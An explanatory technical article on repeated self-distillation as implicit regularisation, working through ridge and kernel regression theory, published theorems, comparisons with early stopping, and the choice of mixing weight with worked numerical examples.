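# Repeated self-distillation as implicit regularisation: when retraining a model on its own predictions helps and when it hurts

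## What self-distillation is and what is needed to follow the results

In self-distillation, a machine learning model trains on the predictions of an earlier model with the same architecture. The first model, called the teacher, learns from labelled examples. It then predicts a label for each of those examples, and a new model, called the student, trains on the predictions. The student can then serve as the teacher for another student. Students often do better than their teachers on unseen data, but accuracy can fall again after too many rounds.

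In its plainest form the procedure runs as follows:

1. Fit a model to the training inputs and their given labels, meaning the labels that came with the data. This is round 0.
2. Use the fitted model to predict a label for every training input.
3. Start a new model of the same architecture from scratch and fit it to the same inputs, with the predictions as targets. This is round 1.
4. Go back to step 2 with the new model, and stop after a chosen number of rounds.

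Mobahi, Farajtabar and Bartlett (2020), in *Self-Distillation Amplifies Regularization in Hilbert Space*, point out that self-distillation receives no new information about the task after step 1 and only repeats training. The teacher's predictions come from the same inputs and labels that the student could have used directly, so it is not obvious why the student should do better.

Self-distillation grew out of model compression, where it seemed clearer why training on a model's predictions helps. Hinton, Vinyals and Dean (2015), in *Distilling the Knowledge in a Neural Network*, trained a small network to match the class probabilities of a large one. On images of handwritten digits, the large network made 67 test errors. A small network made 146 with ordinary training and 74 when it also had to match the large network's probabilities. They attributed the improvement to information in the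 probabilities of the wrong classes. For example, a picture of a BMW is very unlikely to be mistaken for a garbage truck, but that mistake is still far more likely than mistaking it for a carrot, and the label "BMW" alone doesn't include this information. Later papers call it dark knowledge.

That explanation suits a strong teacher with a weak student much better than it suits two models of equal size. As Das and Sanghavi (2023) remark in *Understanding Self-Distillation in the Presence of Label Noise*, a student of equal size has the same capacity as its teacher to learn from the data. Yet Furlanello, Lipton and colleagues (2018) found in *Born-Again Neural Networks* that students identical in design to their teachers beat them on image and language tasks, with diminishing returns from further rounds. Li and co-workers had already reported a gain from one round in 2017. In *The Effect of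 Optimal Self-Distillation in Noisy Gaussian Mixture Model*, Takanami, Takahashi and Sakata (2025) describe the two main hypotheses in the literature. The first is dark knowledge, and the second is denoising, which means that some of the given labels are wrong and the teacher's predictions contain less of that error.

Borup and Andersen (2021), in *Even your Teacher Needs Guidance*, proved that for one family of models, kernel ridge regression, one can calculate the predictions after any number of rounds directly from the original labels, without training the models in between. The whole chain is therefore another method of turning the same data into a predictor. Two methods can differ in accuracy even when they use the same data. For example, the mean of ten noisy thermometer readings is a better guide to the temperature than the last reading alone. This partly explains how self-distillation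 can help without new data, but not when it beats a single fit.

### Variants of the procedure

Most studies change something in the four steps, and the changes matter a good deal for the results. A common one is to keep the given labels in play. The student then minimises a mixed loss,

(1 − ξ) × loss(given label, student's prediction) + ξ × loss(teacher's prediction, student's prediction),

where the loss measures how far apart two values are and ξ is the mixing weight, which many papers call the imitation parameter. With squared error this amounts to fitting a blended target, (1 − ξ) times the given label plus ξ times the teacher's prediction. Setting ξ = 0 gives the teacher back. Setting ξ = 1 is pure distillation, where the given labels play no part in the student's training. Practitioners normally keep ξ between 0 and 1, but Das and Sanghavi drop that restriction, and so do Dang, Patil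 and Rinaldo (2026), in *Optimal Unconstrained Self-Distillation in Ridge Regression*. A weight above 1 puts a negative weight on the given labels, and a weight below 0 pushes the student away from its teacher.

Over several rounds the weight can change each time, as it does in the algorithm of Pareek, Du and Oh (2024), in *Understanding the Gains from Repeated Self-Distillation*. They mix every round's predictions with the original labels, which is anchored mixing. Recursive mixing combines the predictions with the previous round's targets instead, so that the original labels enter later rounds only through earlier blends. (Readers who go to the papers should know that Borup and Andersen's weight α belongs to the given labels, so it equals 1 − ξ, and that they count the first fit as step 1.)

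The inputs can also change between rounds. In same-input rounds, the teacher labels the original training inputs again. In fresh-input rounds, it labels new ones, which is close to self-training, an older technique for using unlabelled data. *Why Self-Training Helps and Hurts* (Wu, Yang and Sun, 2026) analyses a version in which every round draws an independent set of inputs and the previous model labels all of them. The new inputs come unlabelled, so the first training set is still the only source of right answers, but the teacher's mistakes no longer fall on the same inputs each round.

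In classification, the teacher can pass on either soft or hard pseudo-labels. A soft pseudo-label is its full set of probabilities, say 0.8 for "cat" and 0.2 for "dog". A hard pseudo-label is only the top-ranked class, "cat". Takanami and colleagues connect the two with an inverse temperature, a number that multiplies the teacher's raw score before it is converted to a probability. As this number grows, the probabilities move towards 0 and 1, so the soft label approaches a hard one. *Retraining with Predicted Hard Labels Provably Increases Model Accuracy* (2024) studies retraining with hard labels on the original training inputs. Hard labels discard the teacher's confidence and any dark knowledge, so if they work about as well as soft ones, dark knowledge cannot be contributing much.

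All of these variants use the teacher's predictions unchanged. Generative models, which produce text or images, usually supply random samples instead. A language model computes a probability for every possible next word, and a student could train on those probabilities, but more often it trains on text sampled from them. Each draw adds random variation, and the sample may leave out rare outputs. The literature on model collapse, the loss of quality or variety when generative models train over generations on model-generated samples, is largely about this case. In Wu and colleagues' algorithm, by contrast, noise enters only with the first set of labels.

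A conclusion about one variant may not hold for another. Mobahi and colleagues find that too many rounds of pure distillation hurt, while Pareek and colleagues find that extra rounds never hurt if every mixing weight is optimal. Both findings are correct because they apply to different procedures.

### Noise, overfitting and regularisation

The labels given in a training set are rarely perfect. An annotator may click the wrong class, or an instrument may read slightly high. In regression, where labels are numbers, the usual model of this label noise is a random error with mean zero and variance σ² added to each true value. In classification, it is that some fraction of the labels has been switched to a wrong class.

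A flexible model can overfit, which means it fits the noise in the training labels along with the pattern and so predicts well on the training set but badly on new data. A model that is too rigid underfits because it misses part of the pattern. Statisticians define bias and variance by imagining that the labels are collected many times, with new noise each time, and that the model is refitted to each set. Bias is the difference between the average of those fits and the truth, and variance measures how much the fits scatter around their average. Expected squared prediction error is the sum of squared bias, variance and the noise in the new label. No method can remove that noise, so theorists mostly study the sum of the other two terms, called the excess risk.

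Regularisation is anything that keeps a model from fitting its training data too closely. It lowers variance but increases bias. Explicit regularisation is a term added to the objective, such as a penalty on large coefficients. Implicit regularisation comes from the training procedure instead. Self-distillation is implicit regularisation because the objective can stay the same from round to round, with only the targets changing, and the final model still behaves as if it had been regularised more strongly.

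### Ridge regression, one direction at a time

Ridge regression is a model simple enough to show all this by hand. Hoerl and Kennard proposed it in 1970, according to Hastie (2020), in *Ridge Regularization*. Take a table X with one row per training example and one column per feature, and a list y of labels. A linear model multiplies each feature by a coefficient and adds up the results. Ordinary least squares picks the coefficients θ that make the squared error as small as possible, and ridge regression adds a penalty λ on their squared size:

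minimise ‖y − Xθ‖² + λ‖θ‖².

The penalty's effect is easier to see along the data's own axes. Suppose the features are people's height and weight, each measured from its average. The two rise together, so the points form a long, thin cloud. Its long axis is roughly overall size, and its short axis is roughly weight relative to height. These axes are the data directions. Any table X has a set of them, at right angles to one another, and the singular value decomposition finds them. Each direction has a singular value s, which measures how far the training data spread along it. The larger s is, the more evidence the data contain about how the label changes along that direction.

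Because the directions are at right angles, the ridge problem falls apart into separate problems, one for each. Write c for the labels' component along a direction (how strongly the labels rise and fall with position on that axis) and a for the model's coefficient there. The model's prediction then has component s·a, and the cost is

(c − s·a)² + λa².

Setting the derivative with respect to a to zero gives a = s·c/(s² + λ). Multiplying by s gives the component of the prediction:

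s·a = [s²/(s² + λ)] × c.

The fraction in brackets is the shrinkage factor, the share of the labels' component that the fit keeps. With no penalty it is 1. With λ = 1, the fit keeps 90 per cent of the component along a direction with s = 3 and 10 per cent along a direction with s = 1/3. Ridge regression therefore shrinks the components along poorly supported directions most.

Bias and variance follow quickly. Let b be the true coefficient along the direction, so that c equals s·b plus noise of variance σ², and write h for the shrinkage factor. The expected squared error in that direction is

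(1 − h)²s²b² + h²σ²,

with squared bias on the left and variance on the right. Bandeira, Singer and Strohmer (2026), in *Mathematics of Data Science*, give the matching formula for error in the coefficients, and *Optimal ridge regularization revisited* (2026) has the same bias term for predictions. A made-up case with three directions, each with b = 1 and σ² = 1, shows the trade. Every cell gives squared bias plus variance.

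| Singular value s | λ = 0 | λ = 1 | λ = 9 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 0 + 1 = 1 | 0.09 + 0.81 = 0.90 | 2.25 + 0.25 = 2.50 |
| 1 | 0 + 1 = 1 | 0.25 + 0.25 = 0.50 | 0.81 + 0.01 = 0.82 |
| 1/3 | 0 + 1 = 1 | 0.09 + 0.01 = 0.10 | 0.11 + 0.00 = 0.11 |
| Total | 3 | 1.50 | 3.43 |

A moderate penalty halves the total error, mostly by reducing error in the weak direction, where the noise is much larger than the signal. The heavy penalty produces more total error than no penalty. Nearly all of the error it causes is in the strong direction, where the signal was well worth keeping.

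The best shrinkage factor for a direction is s²b²/(s²b² + σ²), the signal's share of the signal and noise combined. Bandeira and colleagues identify this as the Wiener filter from signal processing. Ridge regression reaches it when λ = σ²/b². If the true coefficients have about the same size in every direction, one λ suits them all. If they differ, any single λ shrinks some directions too much and others too little. Self-distillation can help in that case because fitting a ridge model to another ridge model's predictions generally produces a set of shrinkage factors that no single ridge penalty can match.

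Nobody knows b in practice, so people choose λ by cross-validation. They hold out part of the data, fit on the rest, and take the λ that best predicts the held-out part. A student may beat its teacher only because the teacher's λ was badly chosen. Beating the ridge model with the best possible λ is much harder, and Dang and colleagues treat the two as separate questions.

Studies also differ in how they define error. Pareek and colleagues keep the training inputs fixed and measure excess risk at those inputs. Dang and colleagues measure it at new inputs, which is closer to what a user cares about. Das and Sanghavi measure the error in the coefficients, which gives more weight to mistakes along weak directions. The scale of λ also varies between papers. Dang and colleagues and Wu and colleagues average the squared error over the n examples, so a value of λ in their papers corresponds to nλ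 in the formulas above.

### Kernel regression

Kernel ridge regression extends the same calculation to curved functions. Hastie shows that ridge predictions depend on the inputs only through the inner products between pairs of examples, which roughly measure how alike two examples are. Kernel ridge regression replaces the inner product with another measure of similarity, called the kernel, such as one that fades with distance. The similarities between training inputs form a square table K. The prediction for a new input is a weighted sum of its similarities to the training inputs, and with a nonlinear kernel this sum can be a curved function of the input. The directions are now the eigenvectors of K, which are patterns of values across the training inputs, each with an eigenvalue d. The shrinkage factor is d/(d + λ), and in the linear case d is s². With most smooth kernels, broad patterns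 have large eigenvalues and rapid wiggles have small ones, so the penalty shrinks the wiggles most.

Two of the main theoretical papers use this setting but differ in how they set the penalty. Borup and Andersen keep λ the same in every round. Mobahi and colleagues set a fixed limit on the training error in each round, measured against that round's targets, and adjust the penalty to meet it.

Kernel results matter for neural networks because extremely wide networks, trained in small steps on squared error, behave like kernel regression. The architecture determines the kernel, which is called the neural tangent kernel. Both papers rely on this link. Real networks have finite width, and the approximation can be poor for them, so the kernel theory's predictions may not hold and need to be tested.

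## Theory: retraining only on the model's own predictions

Pure distillation is the simplest version to analyse because every round applies the same kind of fit to the previous round's output. Mobahi and colleagues worked out what this does in kernel regression. In their set-up, each round finds the smoothest function that fits its targets well enough. "Well enough" means that the mean squared error on the n training examples is at most a tolerance ε, which the user chooses. Smoothness comes from a roughness score R(f), which is zero only for the function that equals zero everywhere. One such score, for functions that equal zero at both ends of an interval, is the integral of the squared second derivative. It is large when a function bends a lot. The problem in each round is

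minimise R(f) subject to (1/n) Σ (f(xᵢ) − yᵢ)² ≤ ε.

The analysis uses a tolerance on training error instead of a fixed penalty because people who train large models often use that error to decide when to stop.

If the labels are so small that their mean square is already below ε, the zero function meets the tolerance and is the smoothest choice. Otherwise the best function uses up the whole tolerance, since any slack would allow a smoother one. Its training error is then exactly ε, and it is the solution of a kernel ridge regression with some penalty λ:

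f(x) = g(x)ᵀ (G + λI)⁻¹ y.

The roughness score determines the kernel. G is the matrix of similarities between training inputs, and g(x) is the vector of similarities between x and each training input, both divided by n. I is the identity matrix. Along a direction with eigenvalue d, the shrinkage factor is d/(d + λ), as before.

The tolerance determines λ. If c is the labels' component along a direction, the fit misses a share λ/(d + λ) of it, so λ has to satisfy

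(1/n) Σ [λ/(d + λ)]² c² = ε,

where the sum runs over all directions. The left side grows with λ, so there is exactly one solution. It has no general formula, which is why the theorems below contain bounds instead of exact values. (In the paper, the letter c stands for this penalty and λ for its reciprocal.)

### What changes from round to round

The inputs never change, so G and its directions are the same in every round. Each round therefore multiplies every component by one more shrinkage factor, and after round t the prediction's component along a direction is

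[d/(d + λ₀)] × [d/(d + λ₁)] × … × [d/(d + λₜ)] × c.

The penalty λ also rises every round, because the new targets are smaller than the old ones in every direction. With the old λ, the training error would be below ε, so λ has to increase until the error reaches ε again.

Compare a strong direction with a weak one, meaning one with a smaller eigenvalue. Round i multiplies the ratio of their retained shares, strong over weak, by

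(1 + λᵢ/d_weak) / (1 + λᵢ/d_strong),

which is always greater than 1. The weak directions therefore fade first, and the function comes to depend on fewer and fewer of the patterns it started with. Mobahi and colleagues call this sparsification. One of the reviewers for NeurIPS, the machine learning conference that accepted the paper by Mobahi and colleagues, found the word misleading because the weak entries become small and not zero. A footnote in the paper explains that they mean it in a relative sense.

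Their Theorem 5 gives a minimum rate for this. Let r be the root-mean-square size of the labels divided by √ε, so that r = 10 means the labels are ten times as large as the error the user allows. After t fits, counting round 0, the ratio of retained shares is at least

[(r − 1 + d_min/d_weak) / (r − 1 + d_min/d_strong)]ᵗ,

where d_min is the smallest eigenvalue. The proof puts a floor under the penalty. In round 0 the penalty cannot be less than d_min/(r − 1), and it only rises after that, so the same floor works for every round. The actual ratio can be much larger. The theorem applies as long as t is at most (r − 1)/κ, where κ is the largest eigenvalue divided by the smallest.

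### Solution collapse

The targets shrink every round but the tolerance ε stays fixed, so the targets' mean square always falls to ε or below after a finite number of rounds. The zero function then meets the tolerance, and every student from that round on predicts zero everywhere, which is called solution collapse.

Mobahi and colleagues prove that at least (r − 1)/κ rounds are possible before the solution collapses. With eigenvalues 9 and 1, κ is 9, so r = 10 guarantees one round. Smooth kernels often have κ in the thousands or more, so the bound usually guarantees less than one round for them. The same reviewer could not see what insight this bound gave.

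A short geometric argument gives a better bound. If we treat the n targets as a vector, each fit lies exactly √(nε) from its targets, so after t fits the predictions are at most t√(nε) from the original labels. The labels have length r√(nε), so the targets for round t have length at least (r − t)√(nε). Collapse requires a length of √(nε) or less, so it cannot happen while t is below r − 1, whatever κ is. In the example with r = 10, collapse cannot happen in the first eight rounds.

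A smaller tolerance ε allows more rounds, but each round changes less. To find the net effect, Mobahi and colleagues evaluate Theorem 5's bound for the least separated pair of neighbouring directions at the last guaranteed round. They prove that this value rises as ε falls, and conclude that ε should be as small as possible if the goal is a sparse solution. It cannot be zero, because the first fit would then reproduce the labels and so would every later one.

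As ε approaches zero, their number approaches

exp[(d_min/κ) × (1/d_weak − 1/d_strong)]

for the least separated pair. This limit can never exceed e^(1/κ). For eigenvalues 9 and 1 it is 1.10, which guarantees only that the strong direction keeps a share 10 per cent larger than the weak one does. With κ = 1,000 the guaranteed difference is about a tenth of one per cent at most. The theorems prove which way self-distillation pushes, but the size of the effect has to come from direct calculation.

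### The same rounds with a fixed penalty

Borup and Andersen keep λ the same in every round, so the share retained after round t is exactly [d/(d + λ)]ᵗ⁺¹. The predictions decay towards zero but never reach it in a finite number of rounds. Abrupt collapse therefore results from holding the tolerance fixed, not from self-distillation in general. When Borup and Andersen fitted 11 noisy points from a sine curve with λ = 0.2, the fit improved at first, then became too flat and gradually shrank towards zero. Giving the original labels enough weight in the targets prevents the decay to zero whether λ or the tolerance is fixed.

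Two directions are enough to see when a round helps. Take ridge regression with λ = 1, noise variance σ² = 1, and squared singular values s² of 9 and 1. The shrinkage factors are 0.9 and 0.5 in round 0, 0.81 and 0.25 in round 1, and so on. Call s²b², the square of the true pattern's component along a direction, its signal energy. With h as the share retained after all the rounds so far, the earlier formula for the expected squared error becomes

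(1 − h)² × energy + h²σ².

The table shows the total over both directions when one has a signal energy of 10 and the other has none. The last column is for ridge regression on the given labels with the best λ for each case.

| Where the signal is | Round 0 | Round 1 | Round 2 | Round 3 | Best ridge |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Strong direction | 1.16 | 1.08 | 1.28 | 1.62 | 1.10 |
| Weak direction | 3.56 | 6.34 | 8.20 | 9.22 | 1.89 |

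When the signal is in the strong direction, round 1 lowers the variance by 0.34 and raises the squared bias by 0.26, so the error falls. Round 2 lowers the variance by only 0.17 and raises the squared bias by 0.37, so the error rises. Round 2 has less noise to remove, and each further cut to the signal adds more to the error because the bias is squared.

Round 1 also does slightly better than the best ridge fit. It keeps 81 per cent of the strong component and 25 per cent of the weak one. A ridge penalty that kept as much of the strong component would keep 32 per cent of the weak one, and so more noise.

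When the signal is in the weak direction, the first round raises the error from 3.56 to 6.34, and later rounds raise it towards 10, the error when no signal is left. The teacher keeps only half of the signal, and each round halves what remains.

The teacher's penalty also matters. The student beat the best ridge fit only because its teacher used a weaker penalty than that fit did. When the teacher uses the best penalty, one pure round raises the error in both cases, from 1.10 to 1.34 and from 1.89 to 1.98.

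A model that shrinks too much needs the opposite of self-distillation. *Recursive Bias Estimation and L2 Boosting* (2008) studies fitting the residuals (the labels minus the predictions) and adding the result to the first fit. For methods like ridge regression, each step lowers the bias and raises the variance. In the example above, one step lowers the error from 3.56 to 2.17 when the signal is weak, where self-distillation hurts, but raises it from 1.16 to 1.54 when the signal is strong. This step is equivalent to one round of self-distillation with a mixing weight of −1, which Dang and colleagues allow because they do not restrict the weights.

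Image processing has long used repeated smoothing. Talebi et al. (2012), in *SAIF-ly Boosting Denoising Performance*, recommend applying a filter repeatedly instead of tediously tuning its smoothing parameter.

### Why stronger regularisation is not proof of lower error

Theorem 5 proves that self-distillation regularises more strongly with each round, but not that test error falls, even in the first round. The theorem depends on the eigenvalues, the size of the labels and the tolerance, but not on which directions contain the signal. In both rows of the table for the two-direction example, the strong direction's retained share is 1.8 times the weak one's in round 0 and 3.24 times in round 1, yet the error falls in one row and rises by more than three quarters in the other.

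Mobahi and colleagues go some way towards test error by showing that the whole chain of rounds is equivalent to a single kernel ridge fit with a changed kernel. The new kernel has the same directions at the training inputs. If a direction keeps a total share h after all the rounds, its new eigenvalue is

d† = λ₀ × h/(1 − h),

where λ₀ is the penalty of the first fit. In the example, one round changes the eigenvalues from 9 and 1 to 4.26 and 0.33. A single fit with λ = 1 and these eigenvalues gives the same predictions as the student.

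This allows the use of existing generalisation bounds, which limit how far test error can exceed training error. One such bound uses the Rademacher complexity, which measures how well a class of functions can fit random noise. For a kernel, this complexity is proportional to the square root of the sum of the eigenvalues, and that sum falls every round.

A smaller gap between training and test error does not guarantee a small test error. Pure distillation moves the predictions further from the given labels every round, so the training error on those labels rises while the gap shrinks. The zero function has the lowest complexity but no predictive value. In the example, the sum of the eigenvalues drops from 10 to 4.6 whether the round helps or hurts. Under a tolerance, the penalties depend on the labels, so the new kernel does too, but standard bounds assume a kernel chosen before anyone has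 seen the labels.

One NeurIPS reviewer worried that the paper by Mobahi and colleagues showed something "inherently obvious". Refitting a regularised model to its own predictions regularises it more, which can help if the first fit had too little regularisation. The reviewer argued that it would then be easier to choose a better penalty for the first fit. Another reviewer pointed out that practitioners usually keep the given labels in the student's loss, and doubted that collapse would occur if they did. That reviewer raised the score after the authors replied, and the conference's summary of the reviews called the results "interesting and valuable".

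The objection about tuning is valid when the student beats only a badly tuned teacher. It does not cover every case, since the student with an error of 1.08 beat ridge regression at every possible penalty. But it did so by only 0.02, in an example where all of the signal was in the strong direction.

### The noisy sine example

An example in the paper by Mobahi and colleagues supports the reviewer's point. They sampled sin(2πx) at 11 evenly spaced inputs from 0 to 1 and added noise with a standard deviation of 0.5. They measured roughness as the integral of the squared second derivative and considered only functions that equal zero at both ends. In their plots, the fit improves in round 1 and then flattens, and the solution collapses after round 3. The test accuracy of their image networks rose and fell in the same way.

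The paper plots this example but gives no error figures. Its appendix lists the 11 labels, so anyone can calculate the errors. The next table shows the squared distance between the fit and the true curve, summed over the training inputs.

| | Round 0 | Round 1 | Round 2 | Round 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Squared error | 1.56 | 0.69 | 1.21 | 3.07 |

The first round more than halves the error. However, a single fit to the given labels with ε at about 0.11 also has an error of 0.69, so a better choice of tolerance would have reduced the error as much as self-distillation did.

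The first fit (round 0) was poor partly because noise moved the labels at the two end points to 0.38 and 0.56, while every allowed function equals zero there. These two errors contribute 0.042 to the mean squared error. The code permits a mean squared error ε of 0.045 (the figure's caption gives 0.04, which no allowed function can meet). That leaves only 0.003 for the nine inner points, so round 0 has to follow their noise closely. From round 1 onwards, the targets at the ends are zero and the full 0.045 is available for the inner points. The penalty rises about thirtyfold between the two rounds. Much of the improvement in round 1 therefore comes from correcting a teacher that had hardly any regularisation.

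The end points also make the smallest eigenvalue zero. This violates an assumption of the theorems and makes κ infinite, so the paper's bound guarantees no rounds. The geometric bound still applies and, with r about 3.6 here, guarantees two rounds. Three took place.

Pure distillation shrinks broad patterns least, whether or not they are part of the true curve. By round 3 the fit keeps 89 per cent of the labels' component along the broadest pattern, a single arch, which is all noise because the true curve has no such component. The fit keeps 25 per cent of the component along the full wave, which is the true pattern, and 2 per cent along the next pattern.

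### Whether early stopping does the same thing

Early stopping, a much older way to regularise a model, may be why distillation works, as Dong, Zhang and colleagues (2019) argue in *Distillation ≈ Early Stopping?*. A large network trained to convergence reproduces the given labels exactly, so its predictions add nothing to them. Before convergence, its predictions can differ from the labels in a useful way. In very wide networks trained on squared error, each step of gradient descent multiplies the remaining error along a direction by 1 − ηd, where η is the step size. The network therefore fits strong directions (those with large d) first. If the noise is mostly in the weak directions, a teacher stopped partway has learned most of the signal and little of the noise.

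To test this, they trained a large network on CIFAR-100, a set of small photographs in 100 classes, for between 40 and 200 passes through the data. The teacher trained for 80 passes produced the best student, even though longer training did not make the teacher overfit. The student was a smaller network, so this is evidence about ordinary distillation rather than self-distillation. Mobahi and colleagues also find that a teacher that fits the labels exactly gives the student no information beyond those labels, but they disagree that early stopping can replace the later rounds of distillation.

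They define early stopping as a single fit with a larger ε, and therefore a larger λ. The ratio of the strong direction's retained share to the weak one's is then (1 + λ/d_weak)/(1 + λ/d_strong), which rises from 1 towards an upper limit of d_strong/d_weak as λ grows. Self-distillation multiplies several such ratios, and their product has no upper limit. In the two-direction example, the limit for early stopping is 9, while self-distillation gives ratios of 1.8, 3.2, 5.8 and 10.5 over rounds 0 to 3.

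The argument is correct, but the paper overstates it by adding that early stopping does the "opposite" of sparsification. A larger ε also makes the retained shares less equal, but only up to the ceiling.

In practice, early stopping usually means ending gradient descent after a certain number of steps. Mobahi and colleagues do not cover this because their analysis does not involve an optimiser. In *A Continuous-Time View of Early Stopping for Least Squares*, Ali, Kolter and Tibshirani (2018) show that, for linear least squares, gradient descent that starts from zero and takes very small steps retains a share 1 − exp(−td) after training time t. They also prove that its expected squared error in the coefficients is never more than 1.69 times that of ridge regression with λ = 1/t, whatever the features are. Their formula implies the same ceiling on the ratio of two shares, because this ratio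 approaches d_strong/d_weak for very short training and falls towards 1 as training continues.

A ceiling matters only when the shrinkage is heavy enough to come near it. At moderate strengths, stopped gradient descent can suppress the weak direction more than self-distillation does. In the two-direction example, when each method is set to keep 90 per cent of the strong component, ridge regression keeps 50 per cent of the weak component, one round of pure distillation keeps 45 per cent, and stopped gradient descent keeps only 23 per cent. The next table gives the lowest total error each method can reach at its best setting, although choosing that setting would require knowing the truth.

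| Method | Signal in strong direction | Signal in weak direction |
|---|---|---|
| Ridge regression | 1.10 | 1.89 |
| One round of pure distillation | 1.05 | 1.89 |
| Many rounds with a very small penalty | 1.00 | 1.89 |
| Gradient descent, stopped early | 0.96 | 1.91 |
| Best possible share in each direction | 0.91 | 0.91 |

Self-distillation regularises differently from early stopping, as Mobahi and colleagues claim, but the difference is no advantage here. Early stopping gives the lower error when the signal is in the strong direction, and it needs only one training run. When the signal is in the weak direction, all four methods have about twice the lowest possible error, because they all shrink weak directions more than strong ones.

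How much early stopping or repeated self-distillation can improve ridge regression depends on how well the penalty is already tuned. *On Regularization via Early Stopping for Least Squares Regression* (2024) reports simulations of ridge regression with early stopping, using 40 examples and 100 features. Stopping early reduced the error only when the penalty was below its best value, and even then the error was only about as low as with the best penalty and no early stopping. These errors were averaged over many possible true coefficients, with no direction favoured in advance. Ali and colleagues note that when this holds and the coefficients and noise are normally distributed, ridge regression with the best penalty has the lowest average error of any method, so repeated self-distillation cannot improve on it in that case.

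## Theory: one round that mixes predictions with the given labels

Pure distillation can only shrink the fit further, which is the wrong correction when the teacher already shrinks it too much. We can adjust both the size and the direction of the correction by mixing the given labels into the student's targets.

In ridge regression the effect of mixing is easy to work out, because the predictions are linear in the targets: a fit to the sum of two sets of targets is the sum of the two separate fits. The student's targets are (1 − ξ) times the given labels plus ξ times the teacher's predictions. A fit to the given labels alone is the teacher, and a fit to the teacher's predictions alone is the purely distilled model. Therefore

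student = (1 − ξ) × teacher + ξ × purely distilled model.

This holds at every input, old or new, and for every value of ξ, as long as teacher and student use the same training inputs and the same λ. It can also be written as

student = teacher − ξ × (teacher − purely distilled model).

The difference in brackets is what ridge regression gives when we fit it to the teacher's residuals. A positive ξ subtracts some of this fit from the teacher and a negative ξ adds some. Along a direction with shrinkage factor h, the teacher keeps a share h of the labels' component, the purely distilled model keeps h², and the student keeps

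h × [1 − ξ(1 − h)].

### How the mixing weight trades variance for bias

Putting this share into the earlier error formula gives, for each direction,

squared bias = (1 − h)² (1 + ξh)² × energy,

variance = h² [1 − ξ(1 − h)]² × σ².

Das and Sanghavi derived these formulas for the error in the coefficients, where both lines are divided by s². As ξ rises from 0 to 1, the variance falls and the squared bias grows in every direction.

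The total error is a quadratic function of ξ, so it has a single lowest point. For error in the coefficients, Das and Sanghavi find it at

ξ* = Σ (σ²/λ − b²) h(1 − h)² / Σ (σ²/s² + b²) h²(1 − h)²,

where both sums run over the directions. The denominator is always positive, so the numerator decides the sign. The ideal penalty for a single direction is σ²/b². A direction therefore adds a positive term if λ is below its own ideal penalty and a negative term if λ is above it, and ξ* depends on which kind outweighs the other.

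More label noise raises every direction's ideal penalty, and Das and Sanghavi prove that ξ* always rises with σ². ξ* can exceed 1. In the two-direction example with the signal in the strong direction, doubling the noise variance raises the weight that minimises prediction error from 0.77 to 1.45.

A weight above 1 puts a negative weight on the given labels, which Das and Sanghavi call "anti-learning". To see why this can help, consider the extreme case of a direction that contains only noise. The best prediction there is zero, but pure distillation still keeps a share h² of the noise. The student's share reaches zero only at ξ = 1/(1 − h), which is 2 when h = 0.5. The targets are then twice the teacher's predictions minus the labels, and the noise cancels in that direction. It doesn't cancel in a direction with a different h, so a single weight has to be a compromise across directions.

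The next table gives the total error in that example for several weights, again with λ = 1 and σ² = 1. It also includes the best ridge fit for comparison.

| Where the signal is | ξ = −1.5 | ξ = −1 | ξ = 0 (teacher) | ξ = 0.77 | ξ = 1 (pure) | Best ridge |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Strong direction | 1.85 | 1.54 | 1.16 | 1.07 | 1.08 | 1.10 |
| Weak direction | 1.99 | 2.17 | 3.56 | 5.58 | 6.34 | 1.89 |

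The best weight ξ is about 0.77 when the signal is in the strong direction and about −1.5 when it is in the weak one. Practitioners normally keep ξ between 0 and 1. That range includes the best weight in the first row, but in the second row no weight in the range improves on the teacher, and every weight except 0 is worse.

### Why the best weight depends on the slope of the error curve

Das and Sanghavi assume that the true pattern is linear, and they average over the label noise. Dang and colleagues need neither step. They fix one training set, including its noise, and write R(λ) for the teacher's expected squared error on a new example, which may come from a different distribution than the training data.

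Their main tool is an identity that links self-distillation to the penalty. When λ increases, the shrinkage factor h = s²/(s² + λ) changes at the rate −h(1 − h)/λ. The teacher keeps h − h² = h(1 − h) more of each direction than the purely distilled model does. The two expressions differ only by the factor −λ, so

teacher − purely distilled model = −λ × (derivative of the teacher's fit with respect to λ).

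Retraining the model once on its own predictions therefore measures how those predictions would respond to a change in the penalty. Putting this into the formula for the student gives

student = teacher + ξλ × (derivative of the teacher's fit with respect to λ).

For small ξ, the student is almost the same as a ridge fit with penalty λ(1 + ξ). With ξ = 0.1 in the example, the student keeps 89.1 per cent of the strong component and 47.5 per cent of the weak one, while ridge regression with a 10 per cent higher penalty keeps 89.1 and 47.6 per cent. The two fits differ more for larger ξ, because ridge fits follow a curve as λ changes, while the student moves along the straight line tangent to that curve at the teacher.

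The student's expected error on a new example is then

R(λ) + ξλR′(λ) + ξ²D,

where R′(λ) is the slope of the teacher's error curve and D is the mean squared difference between the predictions of the teacher and the purely distilled model. The lowest point of this quadratic is at

ξ* = −λR′(λ) / (2D),

and there the error is lower than the teacher's by λ²R′(λ)² / (4D).

The same algebra also holds for errors averaged over the noise, so we can check it on the example. With the signal in the strong direction, the slope at λ = 1 is −0.232 and D is 0.152, which gives 0.77. With the signal in the weak direction, the slope is 2.09 and D is 0.696, which gives −1.5.

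Since λ and D are positive, ξ* always has the opposite sign to the slope. The best weight is therefore positive if a higher penalty would lower the error (the teacher is under-regularised) and negative if it would raise the error (the teacher is over-regularised). In the example, the teacher with λ = 1 is under-regularised for the strong signal, where the ideal ridge penalty is about 1.6, and over-regularised for the weak one, where the ideal is about 0.11.

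The formula also explains why the best student is strictly better than its teacher at every penalty where the error curve is not flat. At ξ = 0 the student is the teacher, and its error changes at the rate λR′(λ) as ξ moves away from zero. Unless that rate is zero, either slightly increasing or slightly decreasing ξ will lower the error. The only other condition is that D is nonzero, meaning that retraining changes the predictions.

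Dang and colleagues believe they are the first to prove a strict gain at each such penalty, but the appendix to Das and Sanghavi's paper already contains a formula that implies this for error in the coefficients. In that formula, the gain is the squared slope divided by a positive number. Dang and colleagues prove the result much more generally, and they add the sign rule and the identity that explains it.

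A quadratic is symmetric about its lowest point, so every weight between 0 and 2ξ* improves on the teacher. Pure distillation, which has a weight of 1, therefore helps exactly when ξ* is above 1/2. It never helps an over-regularised teacher, because ξ* is then negative, and it makes a teacher with the best penalty worse, because ξ* is then zero. Both results match the numbers in the previous section.

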